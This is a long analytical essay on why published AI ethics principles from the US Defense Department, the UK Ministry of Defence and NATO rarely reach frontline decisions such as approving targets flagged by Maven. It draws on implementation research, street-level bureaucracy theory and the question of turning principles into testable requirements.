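# Why published AI principles fail to reach frontline decisions

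## The published principles and the people meant to apply them

An AI principle is a short published statement of how an organisation intends to build and use artificial intelligence. Many consist of one word, such as "reliable" or "governable", and a sentence of explanation. The US Defense Department adopted five of them in February 2020, NATO adopted six in 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in 2022. Civil government has similar guidance. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep it under human oversight.

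Headquarters staff write the published AI principles, but commanders, analysts and benefits caseworkers far from headquarters make the decisions that most affect people. They settle individual cases for which software has already suggested an answer. They often work without any of the principles in mind, and there is more than one explanation for this.

### A target on a screen

Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Its computer-vision models search drone or satellite imagery and mark possible targets with a yellow box. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an officer can then select a target, compare the available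 weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. It works out to about one target every minute and a half across the whole force, though the average doesn't measure how long any one officer had. Approval can also happen outside a headquarters. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reported trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

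The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the full text of the principles. Only one of the five, "Responsible", has people as its grammatical subject. Under it, personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the use of AI. The subject of the other four is the department or its "AI capabilities", but some of them bear indirectly on what the officer does next. "Traceable" covers the understanding that "relevant personnel" have of the technology, a group that surely includes an officer about to order a strike. "Reliable" limits testing and assurance to defined uses, so the officer could in theory ask whether anyone tested the detector on this kind of object in this kind of terrain. "Governable" covers the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

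The principles apply to cases like this one. *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020), published the day the department adopted them, uses software that scans aerial imagery for targets as its example. But the principles give the officer little beyond an instruction to be careful, which military law and professional duty already required. The five sentences don't specify how long to look at the yellow box, which second source to check, or when to refuse.

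The vagueness is partly deliberate. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, proposed the principles, and its 2019 supporting document, *AI Principles*, includes the US government's defence of the word "appropriate". In 2016 talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats told other states that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. They argued that the right level depends on factors such as the system's functions, its control measures, how the operator interacts with it, the mission and the nearness of civilians. A designer can settle the control measures years ahead, but nobody knows how near the civilians are until the day the weapon is used. The word "appropriate" therefore leaves a real judgment to whoever is there, without specifying which parts of it someone else has already made.

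The department also changed the Defense Innovation Board's wording before adopting it, with mixed effects for the officer. Under the proposal, human beings would remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use, but the adopted version omits outcomes. The proposed "Traceable" principle covered only the understanding of "technical experts", which the department widened to "relevant personnel", including the people who operate the system.

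### Three sets of principles compared

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is longer, with several paragraphs of explanation for each principle. NATO's principles are as brief as the American ones and close to them in wording. The table gives the key words.

| Subject | US Department of Defense, 2020 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
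| Human responsibility | Responsible: "judgment and care" | Responsibility: "clearly defined means" of human control | Responsibility and Accountability: "clear human responsibility" |
| Understanding | Traceable: "appropriate understanding" | Understanding: "appropriately understood" | Explainability and Traceability: "appropriately understandable" |
| Reliability | Reliable: "explicit, well-defined uses" | Reliability: "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Reliability: "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
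| Bias | Equitable: "minimize unintended bias" | Bias and Harm Mitigation: "proactively mitigate" | Bias Mitigation: "minimise any unintended bias" |
| Switching off | Governable: "disengage or deactivate" | No separate principle | Governability: "disengagement or deactivation" |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | Human-Centricity: "full range of effects" | No separate principle |
| Law | No separate principle | No separate principle; the preamble treats existing law as the foundation | Lawfulness: "national and international law" |

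The wording is firmest on engineering. A tester can check whether a system has a defined use and performs within it. The row on understanding, which matters most to someone looking at a yellow box, relies on some form of the word "appropriate" in all three columns.

British officials came closer than the others to describing the officer's problem. They warned that "the sorting and filtering of information presented to decision-makers" can make ideas of control and responsibility less clear, and a yellow box is an example of such filtering. They added that staff may need to know when they should not use a system at all. They also set a specific test. The designated duty holder, the person formally answerable for a risk, should accept a system only if satisfied that he or she can control it to a degree that matches the danger. That check takes place before the system goes into use, and someone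 more senior than our officer usually does it. The Ministry of Defence consulted frontline military personnel while drafting its principles, which apply from "battlespace to back office".

A soldier would encounter NATO's principles through a national ministry, if at all. NATO described them as a "baseline for Allies", intended to help their forces work together and to lead to more detailed best practices. It listed the same six principles in its later AI strategy.

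In the United States, the meaning of the principles has become less certain since January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy. One passage is headed as a clarification of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its programme of putting the principles into practice. The passage rules out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, and it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, was blunter in remarks reproduced in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". "Equitable" is also the name of one of the five principles, whose text concerns unintended bias and does not mention diversity policy. A detector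 that mistakes one region's farm vehicles for military trucks would be biased in the 2020 sense, though the error would have nothing to do with ideology.

The published strategy does not mention the five principles, so it neither repeals nor confirms them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, GAO, still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. An officer who wanted to know whether the principles still apply would have trouble finding someone to ask. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the responsible office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and that its website listed only two officials.

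### From principle to decision

A frontline decision is one that an official, operator or commander makes about a particular person, object or case they are handling, such as approving the target in the yellow box or stopping a family's benefit. Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among actions that the rules allow or fail to rule out. The implementation gap is the difference between a policy as written and what people do in its name.

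Discretion and the gap between published principles and frontline decisions can each exist without the other. An officer who rejects a detection because the footage shows children nearby is using discretion and following the principle. Software that applies a wrong rule to every claimant produces a wide gap while leaving the caseworker no discretion.

Between the published sentence and the decision lie several stages, and a principle can get lost at any of them.

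1. Principle: the published sentence, such as the British one on understanding.
2. Policy: the organisation turns the sentence into rules for its own staff and names the people who answer for them. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) does this for the UK principles, with "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Each part of the ministry, the Ministry of Defence has since reported, nominated a senior officer to see that the right processes exist.
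3. Requirement: someone writes a statement specific enough to test a system or a procedure against it. An invented example would be that the display shows the date of the newest image behind each detection, and that nine in ten trained operators can find it within five seconds.
4. Tested system: engineers build to the requirement, and testers record where the result falls short and under what conditions.
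5. Training and orders: operators learn what the system does badly, and commanders issue orders on what they may do with its output. These include rules of engagement, which tell forces when, where, against whom and with what they may use force. For Maven, the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes courses in preparation.
6. Decision: the officer approves, refuses or asks for more.

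Real programmes seldom go through the stages in this order. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, three years before it had any AI principles, so the principles had to be applied to software that already existed. The British directive also came after many AI projects had begun, as its cover note acknowledges. The note adds that many of the supporting tools were still in development, and it calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. A British operator in late 2024 could therefore have been using a system that did not yet meet the "must" rules, even though they applied to it in full.

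### Where the principle gets lost

A break at any stage looks much the same from outside, because in each case the principle plays no part in the officer's decision. People who agree that this happens can still disagree about the cause.

One explanation is that principles fail at the last stage, when frontline staff apply them. It builds on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of "street-level bureaucrats", public workers who deal with cases directly and have substantial discretion over them. On this account, the principle reaches the officer, who bends it, forgets it or sets it aside because there are forty more boxes to clear before the end of the shift. If that is right, units with the same software, training and orders should differ considerably in how they treat the software's recommendations, and better guidance will change little.

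The rival explanation is that the principles never reach the officer in a usable form, so the officer is not ignoring them. Somewhere between headquarters and the terminal, nobody wrote the requirement or tested that use, or the training covered how to operate the system but not when to distrust the result. If so, one would expect to find missing documents and unfilled posts upstream, and frontline staff who follow clear instructions when they get them. The cover note to the British directive lends this some support. So does *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports that much of the Pentagon's plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026.

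Both explanations can be true of the same strike. It supports the first if the officer disregarded an instruction that someone could follow at the moment of decision, and the second if there was no such instruction. Disregarding the guidance is not always a failure, since the officer may be right to depart from it, as in the case of the children in the footage.

A third view holds that there was never much to lose between publication and the front line, because the principles were always meant for designers and policy writers. Good evidence supports this view. The Defense Innovation Board wanted principles that could lead to "more granular guidelines", which are written away from the front line. It placed the first layer of responsibility with those who control design, requirements, purchasing, testing and training. For decisions in combat it relied chiefly on the law of war, along with rules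 of engagement, the commander's intent and doctrine. British practice also supports this view. An online ethics tool made with the ministry's science laboratory includes a guide, *The UK's AI Principles*, addressed to "an AI developer for defence", and according to the disclaimer in its *Supporting Resources*, the aim is to prompt discussion within project teams.

This seems right as an account of "Reliable" or "Governable", much as nobody expects a driver to have read the crash-test standard for the car. It works less well for "Responsible", since whoever is looking at the screen has to exercise the judgment and care in question. The Defense Innovation Board itself wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers need to understand the technologies under their authority, and the British directive is for staff who use AI systems as well as those who develop them. If the third view holds,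 though, an officer's never having heard of the five principles proves nothing, and the relevant evidence is whether the terminal shows where a detection came from and how old the imagery is.

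## How frontline discretion turns policy into practice

Decades before anyone published AI principles, political scientists were studying how policies change on the way to the people who carry them out. Much of that research goes back to a disappointing federal project in Oakland, California.

### Oakland and the arithmetic of joint action

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US agency that financed public works in depressed areas, chose Oakland to show that federal money could relieve unemployment in a city. It planned to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and expected a private company to lease space, expand and hire minority workers. The project had funding, local leaders supported it and open conflict was rare. Pressman and Wildavsky, in *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984), set out to explain why Oakland had so little to show for it several years later. According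 to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the causes they found were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials had to get clearances from many participants and then maintain each agreement.

Pressman and Wildavsky called this "the complexity of joint action" and quantified it. If a project needs *n* independent agreements, each with probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that they all succeed is *p*ⁿ. They counted seventy agreements in Oakland. Even if each had a 99% chance, the chance of getting all seventy would be just under one half.

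A published AI principle has to pass through seven steps to shape a frontline decision. Staff have to write a policy, write a requirement, build to it, test the result, train operators, issue orders and make a decision in line with all of that. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the principle reaches the decision about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.478). At eight times in ten, the figure falls to about 21%. At either rate, the principle fails to reach the decision more often than not, even if nobody involved is hostile or incompetent.

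Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the calculation was too pessimistic, because it gives each participant only one chance to agree and ignores how one agreement can influence the next. In practice, officials ask again, bundle several clearances into a single deal, get an influential participant to sign early so that others follow, and cut the policy down until people will accept it. The table applies the first three tactics to the seven-step path.

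| Assumption | 90% per step | 80% per step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, all independent | 48% | 21% |
| One retry after a failure, with the same chance as the first attempt | 93% | 75% |
| One retry after a failure, with half the chance of the first attempt | 67% | 41% |
| Seven steps bundled into three, each as likely as a single step was | 73% | 51% |
| Early success helps: every step after the first succeeds 95% of the time | 66% | 59% |

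A single retry helps more than any other tactic here, but only if the second attempt is a fresh one. It helps much less if the same obstacle remains, such as a testing office with no staff.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the original model and found that its conclusion depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of implementation. The same limits apply to the seven-step version, since nobody has measured how often an AI principle gets from policy to requirement, or from training to decision. The arithmetic still shows how several small, ordinary losses can add up to a large one.

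A more serious problem with applying the Oakland case to AI is that an AI project can go ahead without the principle. In Oakland a missing agreement held up the project, and people noticed because there was no building. A targeting system with no written requirement to display the date of its imagery will still run well, and a commander may be very pleased with it. Persistence, Bowen's most powerful tactic, depends on someone noticing that a step has failed.

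Even in Oakland, people disagreed about whether the policy had failed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reported that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects there by the end of 1972. The mayor, John Reading, objected to a favourable newspaper review of the book, writing that the new terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the official figures covered a five-county labour market. If observers could not agree on how many jobs the policy had created, they will find it harder to agree on whether an officer exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

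### When coping routines become the policy

Pressman and Wildavsky took what scholars call a top-down view of implementation, in which the researcher starts with the policy as Washington wrote it and looks for where it went wrong. A bottom-up researcher starts with the people who handle cases, asks what they do all day and why, and treats the written policy as one influence among several. Richard Elmore later turned this into a planning method, "backward mapping", which begins at the frontline decision and works upwards. In the seven-step arithmetic, the officer's decision is one step like any other, but in the bottom-up view it determines what the policy is in practice.

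*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) makes the best-known argument for the bottom-up view. Most people deal with their government through a teacher, a police officer or a welfare worker, and rarely through a legislator. These workers have wide discretion, and their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. If nearly every caseworker in an office asks for a second proof of address, the office requires one, even if the manual does not.

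Lipsky then described the conditions of the work. Time and money are short, and hiring more staff helps only briefly, because a better service attracts more people who need it. Goals are vague or conflict, as when a police officer has to keep order on a street and respect the rights of everyone on it. Good work is hard to measure, so agencies count what they can, and staff come to focus on those measures. Clients mostly cannot go elsewhere, so the agency loses little when they are unhappy.

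People who took the job to respond to individuals therefore cannot do so, and they find ways to cope. They sort cases into types and process each type the same way, and they ration their attention with queues and appointments. Over the years they also lower their expectations of what the job can achieve and of the people they serve, which makes the compromise easier to live with. Lipsky thought that at best workers find forms of mass processing that treat people decently, and at worst they fall into favouritism and stereotyping.

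Lipsky concluded that workers' routines and ways of coping "effectively become the public policies they carry out". This explained how American welfare offices kept down the number of people who sought help, even though workers did not usually tell anyone not to apply. The way workers ordinarily handled cases deterred people.

The same reasoning fits the officer looking at yellow boxes fairly well. Time is short, and the goals of striking quickly and sparing civilians conflict. Headquarters can count strikes per day much more easily than careful refusals. A routine would probably develop, perhaps to look twice only when the software's confidence is low or a marked building is nearby. The routine might be sensible, but it would become the unit's working policy on "judgment and care" without anyone at headquarters having written it.

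Research since 1980 has shown that coping takes more forms than rushing and rationing. A 2015 review by Lars Tummers and colleagues identified three kinds of coping, which are moving towards clients (for example, by bending a rule), moving away from them, and moving against them. Rigid rule-following belongs in the last group, so a worker who does exactly what the procedure says may be coping too. Einat Lavee's contribution to *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery* (Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues, 2025) described workers who give clients their own money, evenings and personal contacts. This help closes gaps for the clients who receive it, but whether a client receives it depends on which worker they get.

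Workers also adapt new software. For *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system*, Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall (2024) interviewed ten social service workers in the Finnish city of Vantaa about 18 months after the rollout of a shared client record system began. Individual workers had considerable freedom to decide how the system would fit into their work, but organisational and wider institutional conditions limited how they could use that freedom. Ten interviews in one city cannot establish how common this is, but the finding suggests that frontline staff can adapt a tool and still be unable to fix its problems.

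Lipsky, often cited for the view that policies fail at the frontline, argued that frontline workers change policy because of "the structure of their work". Others decide how large their caseloads are and what the agency counts. Lipsky also doubted that workers' backgrounds explain much. He cited a review of research on doctors by the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who found that the immediate work setting explained some important parts of their performance much better than their earlier training did.

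*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, a critique based on a qualitative study, faults Lipsky for leaving out senior managers' discretion. Managers also have significant freedom, and how they use it can add to the confusion, contradiction and scarcity that frontline staff have to cope with.

Lipsky's argument weakens the division between failure at the frontline and failure higher up. Suppose an officer skips a check covered in training because a more senior officer has set a pace that allows only forty seconds per target. If Lipsky is right, halving the number of targets will help far more than reminding the officer of the principle. He also held that public managers have found ways to bring street-level work closer to an agency's goals.

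### Ambiguity, conflict and symbolic policies

Neither the top-down nor the bottom-up view fits every policy. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that the better view depends on how ambiguous a policy's goals or methods are and how much the people involved disagree over it. Combining ambiguity and disagreement gives four kinds of implementation, and a different factor mostly decides the result in each. The last column of the table shows where AI policies fit in his grid, which is a matter of judgment.

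| Kind of implementation | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the result | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | "Reliable": test the system for a defined use |
| Political | Low | High | Power | The 2026 US order against models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who takes part | "Traceable": relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding" |
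| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | "Responsible": "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "Equitable" |

Matland's example of administrative implementation was the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, in which everyone knew what to do and mainly needed money and staff. The principle that AI should be "reliable" comes close to this example. Engineers broadly agree on what testing for a defined use involves, so where testing does not happen, the likely reason is a shortage of testers, time or test ranges. A top-down view and the arithmetic of joint action both work well for such a principle.

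His example of experimental implementation was Head Start, the American preschool programme, which began with general aims and developed differently from place to place. The principle that operators should understand their software looks similar. Hardly anyone objects to it, but nobody has settled how much operators need to understand, so the result depends on who runs the course and how interested that person is.

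"Appropriate human judgment" is harder to classify. The phrase causes little conflict while it stays vague, which is part of its appeal to a government negotiating with others. Conflict starts when someone proposes to make it specific, for example by requiring a second source for every detection, because a commander who wants speed will object. Matland saw this trade-off in policy generally and did not regard ambiguity as simply a defect, since clear goals can break up a coalition that agreed to vague ones. The principle is a candidate for symbolic implementation because its meaning in practice depends on who has the most influence locally. A unit whose legal adviser has influence with the commander will end up with a stricter version than a unit whose adviser does not.

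Fairness has also always been ambiguous, because there are several incompatible ways to measure whether software treats groups equally. It is now openly contested too. Since the defence secretary's remark about "equitable AI", an American programme manager may have to defend a request for bias testing before anyone acts on it.

Matland's grid also complicates one test of whether frontline staff are the main cause of the implementation gap. The test checks whether units with the same software, training and orders treat the software's recommendations differently. The grid predicts such differences under symbolic policies too, because local commanders and trainers fill in what the policy leaves open. Differences between units are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and the comparison has to hold local training and orders constant as well as official ones.

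In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work so that the work can continue. This is called decoupling, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. For example, an ethics policy can satisfy a ministry's critics and staff while the people who buy software never have a reason to read it.

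Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied decoupling among product managers, who set priorities for software teams. They interviewed 25 managers, mostly in American technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in such jobs in several countries. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a bad product, but the managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards their leaders set.

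Managers could take some actions without anyone's backing, such as reviewing outputs or protecting private data, but they needed support from above for audits and launch delays. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles. The managers' answers are self-reported, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that the principles caused the practices, because careful companies may be more likely to have both. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that published principles are always empty.

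According to earlier research reviewed by Smith and colleagues, "recoupling", the return of a policy to daily work, usually needs outside pressure or committed senior managers. Both have existed in American defence, where Congress's auditor examines the AI programme. But the department's 2026 strategy no longer mentions the five principles, and on this account an officer's commitment alone would be a weak substitute for that of senior leaders. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, found a similar mismatch in the wider field between the systemic barriers to responsible AI and the narrow technical approaches that exist to address them.

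### How far the theory fits soldiers

Lipsky wrote about civilians who deal with the public, such as welfare workers and teachers, but some of the conditions he described also apply well to soldiers and military officers. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969), an early version of his argument, names three pressures on street-level workers: inadequate resources, physical or psychological threat, and conflicting or ambiguous expectations. A soldier under fire faces more threat than a teacher does. An officer approving strikes from a headquarters hundreds of miles away may face hardly any, but still has too little time and conflicting goals.

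Soldiers are bound by a stricter chain of command than welfare workers. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence, whereas a welfare worker who ignores a circular risks only a mild reprimand. Soldiers can also be prosecuted for unlawful attacks, which gives them a personal reason to be careful that few caseworkers have. Frontline discretion is therefore probably narrower in armed forces, at least for anything that appears in an order.

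Military discipline gives great force to orders and rules of engagement, but none to an AI principle that nobody has written into them. No officer faces a court martial for failing to be "Traceable", and the criminal law that applies to a strike is the law of war, which is older than the principles and does not depend on them. When a principle plays no part in a military decision, then, the better first guess is a failure higher up, and researchers should look for the missing order before blaming the officer.

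Even so, discipline does not make units behave alike. Chiara Ruffa's *Military Cultures in Peace and Stability Operations* (2018) compared French and Italian units serving in the same missions in Lebanon and Afghanistan. The units carried out similar mandates in consistently different ways, which Ruffa attributed to the culture of each army. This is a kind of discretion, but whole units exercise it, and it comes from years of training rather than from one person coping with a queue. Discretion in targeting is probably also shared, since an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander may all handle a case before anyone strikes. Rossi and colleagues draw on research that found social service workers also rely on colleagues when they use their discretion.

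Like soldiers, police officers carry weapons and have ranks, but they also deal with the public, and Lipsky counted them as street-level bureaucrats from the start. In the collection by Raaphorst and colleagues, Gabriela Lotta notes that Brazilian police reportedly felt encouraged by President Jair Bolsonaro to act violently towards groups he had labelled as adversaries. If soldiers respond to their leaders in the same way, a secretary's speech could influence them at the terminal sooner than a five-sentence policy, and might matter more.

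The other large difference is how much the people affected can resist. A benefits claimant can come back the next day, complain, appeal or hire a lawyer. Lipsky thought that part of the conflict over policy takes place in these encounters, between workers and the citizens who resist them. The people in a drone image cannot resist a classification, and usually don't know that there is one. The officer's feedback is a picture of the damage, or an investigation months later. A bad routine in a targeting cell therefore meets less resistance than it would in a benefits office, and could last longer.

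### The case for discretion

Many scholars of public administration think policies work because frontline workers have discretion, since the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. An officer who sees children in the footage and refuses a target that meets every written criterion is doing what the rule-writers would have wanted. Lipsky criticized street-level work but thought that teaching, nursing, policing and judging needed people. "We are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines, he wrote in 1980. Some agencies have since moved many of these decisions into software, which scholars describe as a shift to "screen-level" and "system-level" bureaucracy.

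Fairness may require discretion. Raaphorst and colleagues distinguish equality (treating like cases alike) from equity (treating unlike cases differently so that people end up with similar outcomes). Workers need some freedom to pursue equity, but that freedom also leaves room for stereotypes. Economists who want a smaller state often complain that government rules are rigid. *Sociology, Street-Level Bureaucracy, and the Management of the Public Sector* (2012) addresses that complaint by pointing to the flexibility of frontline workers.

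Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Tony Evans and John Harris, who study social work, have argued that it can increase it. When two rules conflict, someone has to choose between them, and conflicts become more common as rules are added. An officer who has to meet a confidence threshold, keep to a time limit and check a second source will sometimes be unable to do all three.

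The argument for discretion is strongest when the person on the spot knows something that the rule-writer did not. AI decision-support systems can reverse that advantage. A caseworker who has met the family has information that the software lacks, but an officer who sees only a yellow box on an old image may know less than the software's designers, who know on which kinds of terrain it makes mistakes. Telling that officer to use judgment gives them responsibility without the information they need to exercise it. So the same principle can be sound advice in one office and nearly useless in another, depending on what else the person can see. Finding out how people in either position actually treat the machine's advice requires experiments on reliance.

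### Whether "gap" is the right picture

All of these theories assume a principle at the top, a practice at the bottom, and some distance between them. Several recent scholars think this picture is misleading. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) observed that people working on responsible AI keep describing a gap and trying to bridge it with toolkits, guidelines and frameworks. Many of these now exist, but the problem remains. Ruster and Davis questioned the gap metaphor instead of proposing another bridge.

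Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, support the objection with interviews. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they spoke to 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. They chose this field because nearly everyone in it is committed to a good cause, so commercial greed could not fully explain a gap between principles and practice. They argue that people work out what a principle requires when they meet a particular dataset or user, rather than receiving it finished from the top, and that this changes how they understand the principle.

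Privacy is the study's clearest example. One interviewee ran a chatbot for people who might be victims and designed it assuming that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, stores no internet addresses, includes a quick-exit button, and resets sessions after two hours without activity. Another interviewee, who investigates traffickers on the dark web, took privacy to mean protecting the data already in hand, and was willing to use any data available "regardless of any repercussions" if people were being exploited. Both could endorse the same privacy principle, but the principle doesn't settle which meaning is right. An observer would have to decide that before saying that one of them has a wider gap between principle and practice than the other.

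Do-Ngoc and Carmel also traced how an ethical concern can weaken at different points. Some people never notice it. Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, an investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Others notice it but decide that something else matters more. Some want to act but lack the means, like a researcher whose fellowship gave no resources or mandate to work with the tool's intended users. Others leave it to someone else, like the developer who thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applies the technology. Even a concern that shapes a tool's design can have no effect, because the tool never goes into use or its staff leave.

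Most of these people were building or governing systems rather than using them to decide cases, and the researchers relied on what they said without watching them work. The findings therefore apply more directly to the middle of the path than to the officer's decision. They still show a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does, and they identify more points at which concerns get lost. The researcher who lacked the resources to consult future users, for example, thought it right to consult them but didn't.

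Some principles deliberately leave their content open, as the word "appropriate" does. Frontline units never had a complete standard to fall short of, so they have to supply part of it themselves. It therefore matters who takes part and whether anyone outside the unit can object. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* accepts that some narrowing of a principle is inevitable in practice, and suggests asking how reversible it is and how well it responds to outsiders' complaints. If a complaint ever arrives, a commander can reverse a decision about which detections deserve a second look, but can't undo the strikes the unit approved in the meantime.

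## From principle to testable requirement in defence ministries

"Reliable" should be the easiest of the principles to put into practice, because its wording suggests a test. A ministry that cannot turn it into a written requirement probably won't do so for "equitable" or "responsible".

### What someone has to decide first

Suppose a programme office wants a detector that finds military trucks in drone imagery and draws a yellow box around each one. Before testing can start, somebody has to decide what the detector will be used for, under what conditions, what error rate is acceptable, and who will sign for the remaining risk.

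The same detector might count trucks for a weekly intelligence summary, point an analyst towards a stretch of road, or put a vehicle on a list of targets. A mistaken detection hardly matters in the summary, but on the target list it could get a farmer killed. The US principle confines testing to the defined use, so test results for the weekly summary are of little help to an officer approving strikes. But the software runs the same way in either use, and the screen may not show that the use has changed.

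Conditions include terrain, season, weather, the camera, the age of the image and any enemy attempt to fool the detector. Engineers call the full set the operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence's compulsory policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), treats it differently for different machines. Teams that buy a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle must identify the "military delta", meaning the difference between the conditions its maker had in mind and those of a war, and must test for any loss of performance. For digital systems, which include a detector whose boxes only advise an officer, the ministry wrote only that teams "should" identify the conditions. Yet it warned in the same passage that mistakes in digital systems can be harder to notice, because their output is usually not physical.

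The error rate is hard to specify because a detector can miss a military truck or wrongly mark another vehicle, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Even with both rates fixed, the share of marked vehicles that are military trucks depends on where the drone is flying. The table uses a hypothetical detector that examines 10,000 vehicles in each place, marking 95% of military trucks and wrongly marking 1% of other vehicles.

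| Place | Military trucks | Other vehicles | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Share of boxes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply route near the front | 1,000 | 9,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| Ordinary highway | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| City | 20 | 9,980 | 19 | about 100 | 16% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same two error rates in all three places. Yet an officer could trust most of the boxes on the supply route, while five out of six would be wrong in the city. A requirement useful to officers would therefore set a minimum share of correct boxes for a named kind of place.

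The number of images testers need depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that a detector gets *n* images in a row right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/*e*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a hundred, testers need about 300 images without a mistake, and for one in a thousand they need about 3,000. Those numbers cover a single set of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three seasons and two cameras make 24 sets, which raises the total from 300 images to 7,200. A programme with a deadline will test fewer and let someone judge which deserts are similar enough to count as the same terrain.

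The British directive requires "risk owners" to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the life of a system. It sets no scale of dependability and requires only that confidence in a system match the reliance people place on it. This is sensible, since no single number could suit both a uniform-ordering program and a targeting tool. But it also means that two risk owners could read the same test results, reach opposite decisions and both comply. A team that cannot meet one of the directive's requirements may "tailor" it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk.

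### Five choices behind the guidance

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argued in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that defence organisations had gone straight from principles to guidelines and toolkits without working out how to draw requirements from the principles. The three are sympathetic critics. Britain's defence laboratory paid for the research, and Taddeo sits on the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel.

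One of their examples is a set of questions from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The questions ask whether a team has "clearly defined tasks", and the team can answer yes even if no one has decided what counts as clear. Australia's method has a checklist, a risk matrix and an assurance plan for contractors, but they found no explanation in it of how to get from its five broad headings to an ethical requirement. They also reviewed the general literature on AI governance and identified five areas in which a choice about guidance is also an ethical choice. The truck detector is a concrete illustration of their abstract argument.

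A team first has to decide how many stages to divide a system's life into, with checks at each one. Too few stages leave gaps. If a plan covers only design, development and deployment, nobody may retest a detector after a software update or a move to another continent. A plan with dozens of stages catches more, but people stop using it. A country that borrows a detector from an ally also needs the lender's stages to correspond to its own before it can rely on the lender's evidence.

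Then the team has to decide whom to involve, and how. Engineers, testers and lawyers may be enough if the aim is a safe and legal system. A team that also cares about justice to the people affected would want to hear from people who live where the drones fly, who might point out that local farmers drive old army trucks. Blanchard and colleagues distinguished consulting such people from letting them help reach the conclusion. Involving more people, or involving them more deeply, makes the process harder to run, and military secrecy limits how much outsiders can learn about the system.

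Accountability can serve several goals, including compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Checking a system before deployment works well for making it comply, while publishing an assessment afterwards does more for openness and public trust. For the detector, the first would produce a test certificate and the second a log of the boxes it drew wrongly. A ministry that can fund only one has to decide which goal it values more.

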